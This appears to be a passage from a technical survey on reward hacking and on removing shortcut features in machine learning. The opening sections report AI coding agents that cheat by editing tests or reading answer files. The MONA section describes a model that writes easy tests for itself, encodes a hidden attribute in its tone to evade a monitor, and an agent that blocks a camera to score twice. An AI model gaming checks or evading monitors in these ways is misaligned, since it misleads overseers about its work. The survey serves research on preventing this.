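Hiding the tests cut cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to near zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on the original tasks, but prevented only some of the cheating. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by changing the tests.

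The near-zero rate shows that hiding the tests removed the opportunity to cheat, not that the agents had become more honest. Agents can't tailor code to tests they can't read, and most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from code general enough to allow for unexpected tests. Honest performance probably fell because tests also clarify what a specification leaves vague.

Feedback on failed submissions also reveals information about the tests. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

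Some of the most effective remedies did not involve withholding information. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. Honest performance fell only slightly. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

Stricter instructions, which told agents to stop and explain any flawed tests, cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, they cut it only from 66% to 54%. Instructions therefore can't replace restricted access in every setting.

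### Newer agents

Newer models still cheat when they can read the tests, but some cheat much more than others. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All the cheating was on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. That is far above GPT-5's 2.9% in 2025, although the agents had different tools and instructions.

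Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent given openly contradictory tests may repair them and report what it did, which is not cheating. Their own tasks look solvable, and each contains a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but it can access a file that contains the coordinates. An agent that finds the file counts as cheating only if it tries to read or use it.

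Across ten kinds of task, nine current agents cheated at overall rates ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Reminders not to cheat often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted opportunities than newer agents did, and took fewer of those they found. Information is therefore harder to withhold from newer agents. An older agent that rarely searched for an answer key may have missed one in an obscure folder, but a newer agent is more likely to find it and use it, so designers have to put such files where agents cannot access them.

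Withholding information need not reduce honest performance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. Some shortcuts relied on grader files that contained answers. Changes to the environment, including reduced access to files, cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The task success rate hardly changed (83.2% compared with 82.8%).

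The contrast with ImpossibleBench makes sense, because an honest agent has no use for the grader's answers but can learn from the tests. Withholding information that is useful only for cheating does little harm, but when the information also helps with the task, designers have to weigh the reduction in cheating against the loss of that help.

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. The model later trained mainly on example answers had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Other differences in their later training may have contributed, but the gap suggests that exploitation depends on how rewards shape an agent as well as on what the agent can read.

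### Cutting off later rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for the rewards that follow from it, so if an early action makes a later measurement easier to fool, the later reward reinforces that action too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when no single step is enough to fool the measurement. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), truncates the reward horizon so that later rewards can't reinforce the earlier step.

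For an action a in state s, the two methods maximize different quantities:

Ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Without it, the agent would have no reason to do preparatory work that helps only in the future. The overseer must base the estimate on whether the action looks like a good idea, not on what happened afterwards.

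In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code, which the environment graded with those same tests. The reward for writing tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thorough they were. Suppose easy and thorough tests earn the same reward when written, but the model's code always passes the easy tests and passes the thorough ones only 60% of the time. Ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests because the code then earns a higher reward. MONA doesn't pass that reward back to the test-writing step, so training doesn't favor easy tests.

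The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training produced easy tests, high rewards and code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced lower rewards but better code. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, so the difference came from how far ahead each method optimized.

In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the made-up data, the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time.

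With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the swap didn't affect it. Under ordinary training, hiding nationality from the second step failed because the model had created a proxy for it in the first step.

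The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from neural-network results that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

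Farquhar and colleagues explain these results with the control incentives that Everitt and colleagues defined. Under ordinary training, paths run from each action through every later state and reward to the payoff, while under MONA they stop at the current step's reward and approval. Everitt and colleagues had proposed a similar change for a system that recommends posts and might manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. They suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing those preferences.

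An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it can still hack a reward in a single step, for example by flattering a user, so designers have to keep each step small enough to evaluate. Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks also doesn't guarantee that they disappear, since an agent may reach one by accident or for reasons unrelated to this training.

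### When foresight has to come from an overseer

Agents trained with MONA are unlikely to learn strategies whose value only becomes clear from their results. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat a top Go player in 2016, helped by a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, this would only be a disadvantage. But when the reward is a rough measure of what people want, the overseer can't tell whether a strategy that nobody understands is brilliant or a hack.

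How much performance MONA loses depends on how well the overseer predicts an action's future value. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the true future value of an action under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward. Real overseers can only estimate these values. In Camera Dropbox, when approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer reward horizon to do the task at all, and longer horizons made reward hacking more likely.

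When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on outcomes in the loan application experiment, the hacking returned. A frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy. As with the search engine, the overseer has to commit to ignoring data that would be informative if nobody had a reason to manipulate them.

An overseer can ignore outcomes to different degrees. The safest but most restrictive option is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. Approving actions that look useful for the agent to take allows more, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out. Basing approval on a prediction market would allow still more, but traders might notice a hidden hint of nationality, predict a high reward and drive up the approval without telling anyone why.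 If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards the agent based on it, the process is the same as ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. Their language-model experiments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, so they don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on long tasks.

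Heath tested a more realistic overseer in Camera Dropbox by replacing perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and hacked behavior. The best version produced no reward hacking, but it produced the intended behavior only 11.9% of the time. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that rarely succeeds also has little chance to block the camera and score twice, so longer training could increase either the intended behavior or the hacking.

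## What does discarding information cost?

Heath's classifiers stopped the reward hacking in Camera Dropbox, but the agent then seldom did what was intended. Other ways of discarding information have costs too, and they come in four kinds:

- Deleting examples leaves less data to learn from. On MultiNLI, subsampling did 9.1 points worse than the best method.
- If the shortcut is entangled with core features, removing it takes core information too. In the balanced product reviews, a network could ignore the marker only by discarding some information about quality. A reward model also lost much more general accuracy when Wang and colleagues weighted its training pairs by length alone.
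- A discarded shortcut can't help where it still works. In the 95%/80% example, a classifier without the shortcut is 10 points less accurate if the shortcut still agrees with 90% of the labels.
- The learner may settle on a worse solution, even if the remaining features determine the answer exactly and no examples are missing.

Khani and Liang (2020) identified the last of these costs in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Earlier work had attributed accuracy losses to noisy core features or to damage to core features during removal. A Stanford AI Lab article about the study gives a remedy for each cause: richer features (such as sharper images) if the core features are noisy, more precise removal if removal damages the core features, and more varied data if training produces a bad solution.

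### Directions the training data never covers

Khani and Liang used a setting that rules out the other explanations. Each input is a list z of core features, and the target y and the shortcut s are both fixed weighted sums of those features:

y = θ*·z and s = β*·z

There is no noise, so the shortcut s adds no information about y beyond what z provides, and deleting s leaves z intact. But there are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training again picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights (the minimum-norm solution).

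The training inputs vary in some directions and not in others. If Π is the projection onto the directions they cover, Πθ* is the part of θ* that the data can reveal. The two solutions are:

Without the shortcut: core weights Πθ*

With the shortcut: core weights Πθ* − wΠβ*, and weight w = (θ*·Πβ*) / (1 + β*·Πβ*) on s

The second model uses the shortcut because a single weight on s can replace part of several core weights, which lowers the norm. Since s is itself a sum of core features, this model makes the same predictions as one with no shortcut and the core weights

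Πθ* + w(I − Π)β*

Both models are exactly right in the directions that the training data covers. In the other directions, the model without the shortcut has zero weight, while the model with it has w times the shortcut's own weights. The data supports neither choice, so removing the shortcut can make predictions better or worse.

In Khani and Liang's small example, θ* is (2, 2, 2) and β* is (1, 2, −2). The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2. Without the shortcut, the solution is (2, 0, 0), and its squared weights add up to 4. With the shortcut, the solution is (1, 0, 0) and w = 1, and the squared weights, including w, add up to 2. The table shows the weights that each model effectively gives to the core features.

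| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Without the shortcut | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With the shortcut | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The model with the shortcut happens to be right about the second feature and is further off on the third. Removing the shortcut therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in the second feature and helps one whose members differ mainly in the third. (One sentence in the paper has these the wrong way round, but its other remarks agree with the table.)

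The same reasoning gives a general rule. For a test input, let a and b be the amounts that the uncovered directions contribute to the target and to the shortcut. The squared error is a² without the shortcut and (a − w·b)² with it, so removal raises a group's average error when

w² · E[b²] < 2w · E[a·b]

The same removal can help one group and hurt another, depending on how a and b vary together within each group. In the example, if the second and third features are uncorrelated and average zero, removal hurts any group in which the second feature's variance is more than three times the third's.

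### Why balance doesn't prevent it

Balancing the data makes the shortcut and the target unrelated, but the weight w also depends on the core features of the training examples. Khani and Liang proved that, for almost any set of shortcut and target values, removing the shortcut helps for some values of the core features and hurts for others.

In another of their examples, θ* is (1, 0, 1, 0) and β* is (1, 1, −1, −1). The shortcut is 1 for both training inputs, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), while the target is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The shortcut therefore gives no information about the target, but the minimum-norm solution still gives it a weight of ⅓. The first two test inputs in the table are theirs, and the other two show the opposite result with the same trained models.

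| Test input | Shortcut | Target | Prediction without shortcut | Prediction with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −⅓ |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −⅓ |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 3, −1, 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs have the same shortcut and target values as the training data. Removal lowers the average error on the first pair, but it makes both predictions wrong on the second pair, where they had been perfect.

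Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another, much like the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues described in reward models. In one example, two shortcuts each had a weight of ⅔, and removing one raised the other's weight to 1.

### Lipstick and earrings

Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks. One task used 1,000 labeled photographs from CelebA, and the networks had to tell whether the person in each photograph was wearing lipstick. The shortcut was a separate input that recorded whether the person was wearing earrings.

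| Group | Share of data | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

The second task was to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut was identity terms such as "gay". Removing these terms lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments that contained "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

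In these results, accuracy fell where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and rose where it didn't. That would also happen if the networks had merely lost a useful clue, so these results alone don't show that the networks found worse solutions. Better evidence comes from a third task, in which each picture showed two handwritten digits. The label was the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. Removing information about the right digit lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% with 1,000 labeled pictures, and the gap shrank as the training set grew. The left digit therefore contained enough information, but the network needed more examples to learn to use it.

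Their remedy, robust self-training, gets the extra examples from unlabeled data:

1. Train a model that uses the shortcut on the labeled examples.
2. Use this model to label a large number of unlabeled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the shortcut as an input, on both sets.

In the linear setting, with enough unlabeled examples, the new model provably makes the same predictions as the first one. It reconstructs the shortcut's contribution from the core features, so it also repeats the first model's mistakes. The networks did better than this theory predicts. With 50,000 unlabeled photographs, self-training recovered most of the lost overall accuracy on the lipstick task and kept nearly all the gains for people who wore only one of the two items. It helped less with toxic comments, partly because some of the labels were biased.

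### Retraining only the last layer

Engineers can also limit the loss of data to one layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the method that Izmailov and colleagues used on Waterbirds:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer.
2. From held-out data, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
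3. Fit a new last layer to these examples, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps with ten random selections and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, each new last layer learns from only 532 pictures, but the earlier layers have learned from all 4,795 in the training set. The table shows the 2022 results, where "subsampling" means training the whole network on a balanced subset.

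| Dataset | Ordinary, worst group | Subsampling, worst group | Last layer, worst group | Ordinary, average | Last layer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 89.1% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 85.6% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 68.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | not reported | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The gain over subsampling was largest on MultiNLI, where subsampling deletes the most data. The comparison gives last-layer retraining a slight advantage because it also trains on validation data that the other methods use only for tuning.

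The method works only if the earlier layers have learned the core features, which they often have. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. It got only 38.4% of its worst group right, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. Retraining the last layer did less to reduce ImageNet classifiers' preference for texture over shape. Fitting a new last layer to images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81%.

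Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a colored patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into pictures of malignant lesions to test the missing combination.

| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
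|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The retrained model detected many more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Some of this change probably came from the mix of lesions in the data rather than from the patches. Benign lesions made up 88% of the training data but only half of the balanced set, which would tend to make the new layer predict cancer more often.

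Le and colleagues also found signs of entanglement, with some neurons responding to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The last layer can change how much weight a neuron gets but can't separate its two responses. This evidence comes from heat maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

### Why unbalanced data seemed to work

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found evidence that last-layer retraining might not need balanced groups. They split the training data in two, trained a network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other, balancing only the classes. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, even though the groups were equally unbalanced in both parts. They called this a "free lunch"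 and could not explain it.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's representations of the training examples in a class converge toward a single point. In that case, larger groups would dominate that point and bias the last layer, while held-out examples would stay spread out. But the networks did not collapse completely, even after more than three times the usual training.

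The researchers then varied the group balance of the training and held-out sets separately, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining significantly outperformed ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

This explains most of why discarding information seemed to have no downside. On CelebA and CivilComments, the baseline was weak because it balanced the classes by repeating examples, which can fail in long runs. On Waterbirds, the held-out pictures came from the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Some other methods that use no group labels give more weight to examples the first network got wrong, which also balances the groups indirectly. Hill and colleagues say there is still no substantial theory of why ordinary training learns the core features.

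### Keeping everything

Engineers can also change which solution the last layer learns without removing anything. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so a minimum-norm fit tends to favor it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) counter this in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* by rescaling the representation to vary equally in all directions before fitting the last layer. This raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The method relies on shortcuts being the features that vary most, which may not be true of negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI.

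Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, change what the whole model learns. An ordinary classifier estimates how probable each label is given the input. A generative classifier estimates how probable the input is given each label, p(x | y), and picks the label with the highest

p(x | y) · p(y)

For images, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model trained to predict the noise added to a picture, given the picture's label. To classify a picture, they make many copies of it with random noise added, run the model on each copy with every possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they try each possible label at the start and choose the one that makes the text most probable.

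Once an ordinary classifier has learned the shortcut, its loss on the majority examples is close to zero, so those examples hardly change its weights. A generative classifier has to model the entire input, so it keeps learning from the majority examples. The table compares the two kinds of classifier, all trained from scratch without group labels. The last three columns show worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17 (tissue slides), where they show accuracy at a new hospital. FMoW is a set of satellite images.

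| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, hard test | Best other method, hard test | Generative, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

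Generative classifiers did best on all five hard tests, but the margin on CelebA was only half a point. On CivilComments, accuracy on familiar data fell by almost 11 points, so keeping all the information can also reduce accuracy. The diffusion models used a pretrained image encoder that the other classifiers did not have. Replacing it with a simple encoder fitted to each dataset lowered the Waterbirds result to 61.7%, still far above the alternatives, but raised the Camelyon17 result to 93.8%.

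In 2022, last-layer retraining reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with a pretrained network and group labels. None of the other methods in the table had either. Generative classifiers are also slow. They need 200 runs of the model to classify one bird picture, and Li and colleagues call the computation required "currently impractically high".

Generative classifiers don't always avoid shortcuts either. In the 95%/80% example, a perfect generative classifier would calculate the same label probabilities as a perfect ordinary one, so it would follow the shortcut too. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations with a simple linear generative classifier. When the core feature was almost free of noise, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. When they made the core feature much noisier, the generative classifier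 did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar data and the worst group.

### Measuring each cost

Each kind of harm needs its own comparison. To measure how much a smaller dataset hurts performance, engineers can train on a random subset of the same size, as Le Bras and colleagues did when they tested their filter. To detect lost core information, they can test on examples without the shortcut, as He and colleagues did with X-rays that showed no chest tube. To check whether training has produced a worse solution, they can add training data and see whether the gap between the models with and without the shortcut closes.

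A working shortcut raises average accuracy on data like the training set, so that average overstates the accuracy lost by discarding the shortcut if it later stops working. Kirichenko and colleagues weighted each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, which assumes that 95% of birds still match their backgrounds, and found that retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 3.9 points. Le and colleagues repeated the experiment but averaged over test pictures in which half of each kind of bird appeared on each background, and found that average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%.

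An average can also hide large changes that cancel out. Removing the earrings input lowered accuracy by only 1 point overall, but by 10.9 points for people who wore both lipstick and earrings. Holstege and colleagues also report an average that counts every group equally, which gives small groups more influence but can still hide a loss. For the skin lesions, that average rose from 80.9% to 89.5%, and accuracy on the group that was originally worst rose by 21 points. But false alarms on benign lesions without a patch rose from about 6% to 22%, which only the separate figure for that group shows.

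## What can these methods guarantee?

In return for these costs, designers can sometimes get a proof. The strongest one applies to any system that computes its output Ŷ from a representation Z and nothing else. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, the output then carries no more information about an attribute A than the representation does:

I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A)

Someone who already has Z learns nothing more about A from Ŷ. Z and Ŷ together therefore hold exactly as much information about A as Z alone, so Ŷ can't hold more than Z does.

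In the 95%/80% example, a representation that keeps only the core feature holds 0.22 bits of information about the shortcut. No predictor, however large, can identify the shortcut from that representation more than 77% of the time. LEACE's theorem, by contrast, covers only linear predictors. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) uses the zero-bit case to prove that fair representations produce demographic parity. *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome* (2021) describes methods that rely on the same inequality to stop predictions from revealing which site supplied the data.

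### When the theorem applies

A representation with zero bits of information about an attribute must exclude every proxy for it as well as the attribute itself, so deleting a column is rarely enough. Hiding two attributes one at a time also may not hide the pair. Suppose gender and age group are unrelated, and each has two equally common values. A representation that records only whether an applicant is either a young woman or an older man holds no information about gender or age group alone, but it reveals the applicant's gender to anyone who knows their age group.

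The output must also have no other source of information about the person, such as the original application.

The representation also has to be free of the attribute in deployment, not just in the training data. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that independence can disappear when the share of positive labels changes in one group. In the earlier loan example, a lender approved 45% of each group. In the first group, that meant 45 of the 60 people who would repay. In the second, it was all 30 who would repay and 15 of the 70 who wouldn't. If 60% of the second group would repay in a later year, the same rule approves 69% of that group and still 45% of the first. A representation that is independent of the attribute only among people with the same label keeps that independence when the share changes, as long as the people with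 each label in each group have the same mix of characteristics as before.

The guarantee that permanent masking gives for the covered part survives any change in the population, but it doesn't extend to proxies.

Independence also doesn't guarantee other kinds of fairness. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, Parikh and colleagues made the representation nearly independent of the attribute. This cut the gap in approval rates from 40 percentage points to 4, but the gap in error rates among people with the same label grew from 28 points to 40. Aiming instead for independence among people with the same label cut the error-rate gap to 8 points on Adult, but raised it from 20 points to 28 on a dataset about crime.

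### Why a failed attack proves little

Designers can't measure I(Z;A) directly in a network, so they usually train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the attribute. For an attribute with two equally common values, 56% accuracy proves that the representation holds at least 0.01 bits. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better probe might still succeed.

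*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed how much better a new network can do than the adversary used in training. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict the sentiment of a tweet, or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the networks' representations. The adversary did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. New networks of the same design as the adversary, trained on the finished representations, were right between 56.0% and 63.1% of the time.

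Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. In the sentiment task, the new network's accuracy at predicting race was 64.5% without an adversary, 56.0% with one and 54.8% with five at once. With ten, the main network could no longer learn its task. Elazar and Goldberg also found that new networks could recover the attributes even from the tweets the adversary had trained on, so the problem was not limited to unseen tweets.

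The bottleneck penalty puts an upper bound on the information a representation holds about its input. If the representation holds at most 10 bits about the whole input, it holds at most 10 bits about any attribute of it. But a yes-or-no attribute amounts to at most one bit, and the digit classifiers of Alemi and colleagues worked best with a bound between 10 and 100 bits, which is too loose to show that information about such an attribute has been discarded.

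### Probes that find the wrong feature

Methods that use a probe to decide what to remove can also fail when the probe succeeds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on the task's own features even when the attribute's features alone would give perfect accuracy.

For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, the first for the attribute and the second for the task. The attribute is "yes" for (1, 1) and (3, −1), and "no" for (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number classifies the attribute perfectly, but the nearest examples are only 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally keeps every example 1.41 units away, so max-margin training selects it. Projecting out that probe's direction turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which erases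 their task information. A second round of projection turns the other two examples into (0, 0) as well.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help them predict the label. A sound removal method should leave such classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, repeated null-space projection reduced them to guessing unless the attribute and the label were unrelated in the data used for removal. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because in one synthetic task, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing the attribute shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Adversarial training also made some classifiers start using the attribute when they had not used it before. LEACE calculates its directions without training a probe, so the proof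 doesn't apply to it.

They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's test, because a network can hold information that it never uses. The objection is fair if the concern is one classifier's decisions, but weaker if other people will build on the representation, since they could use any information it still holds.

### Exceptions that stay memorized

A network can stop relying on a shortcut and still memorize individual training examples that broke the pattern. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) measured this with an attack that predicts whether a network trained on a particular example. The attack compares the network's confidence on that example with that of other networks, half of which trained on it.

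The attack identified 31% of the training pictures in the most exposed Waterbirds group, compared with 3% in a majority group, with false alarms limited to about 3%. In the exposed group, the rate was still 31% with group DRO and 33% with last-layer retraining, although both methods improved worst-group accuracy. CelebA showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that memorization is spread over many layers, so a new last layer can't undo it. They tested only two robust methods, but subsampling seems unlikely to do better, because it keeps every example of the smallest group.

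A hospital's model can therefore become fair to patients with a rare combination of traits while still exposing their records. Protecting those records requires a separate method, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. Differential privacy gave the worst CelebA group some protection but reduced accuracy, and it made no significant difference on Waterbirds.

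### What the data cannot reveal

Much of this assumes that someone has already identified the feature to remove, which can't be done using only data from a single source. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) notes that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable.

Training data from several environments helps only if the shortcut varies between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proves this for a model in which each shortcut feature equals the label times a strength, plus noise. If the strengths are the same in every environment, all the environments have the same distribution, and even unlimited data can't distinguish the shortcut features from the core ones. For example, if a metal token predicts the diagnosis equally well at every training hospital, comparing the hospitals can't reveal that it is a shortcut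 and not a sign of the disease.

If the strengths do vary, and vary in enough different directions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m · γ²)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of core features, m is the number of environments and γ measures how much the shortcuts' strengths differ between environments. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, as does having a quarter as many environments. In simulations, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate test, using ten times as much data raised it from 70% to 100%.

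More varied environments can help ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) as well as invariant risk minimization (IRM). On colored digits, they raised worst-group accuracy from 54% to 76% for ERM and from 61% to 84% for IRM.

Even when the data determines the core features, finding them may take too much computation. The paper constructs problems that a learner can solve with a moderate amount of data by trying every candidate. Any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve a search problem that the paper assumes to be hard. The number of possible sets of core features grows from 4,845 when 4 of 20 features are core to about 10⁴¹ when 20 of 1,000 are.

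This second result is a worst case, and it rests on an unproven hardness assumption. According to the paper, the assumption doesn't follow directly from the better-known planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. Many practical problems are easier. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the shortcut's correlation with the diagnosis was 0.9 at one and 0.5 at the other, while the core feature's was 0.6 at both. Comparing correlations is enough to expose this shortcut, but it would miss one whose correlation was the same at both hospitals.

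### Removing one shortcut at a time

Removing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, as in Khani and Liang's example. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset of pictures, UrbanCars, to measure this effect. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also contains an urban or country background and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures.

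The table shows the results of using subsampling to balance the data by one shortcut or both. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues point to the wrong kind of car.

| Balanced by | Accuracy on the training mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
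| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing by background alone more than tripled the loss from a misleading object, and balancing by object alone roughly quadrupled the loss from a misleading background. Balancing by both removed most of the reliance on either, but overall accuracy fell steeply, probably because too little data remained. Balancing one such shortcut leaves 10% of the training set, balancing two leaves 1%, and balancing three would leave 0.1%.

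Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature casts a weighted vote. Suppose the core feature has a weight of 2, the background 3 and the object 4. If only the object is misleading, the right answer wins by 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. If the designers then remove the background, the right answer loses by 2, because the background, though a shortcut, had been offsetting the object's vote. If both cues are misleading, the right answer loses by 5 before the removal and by 2 after it.

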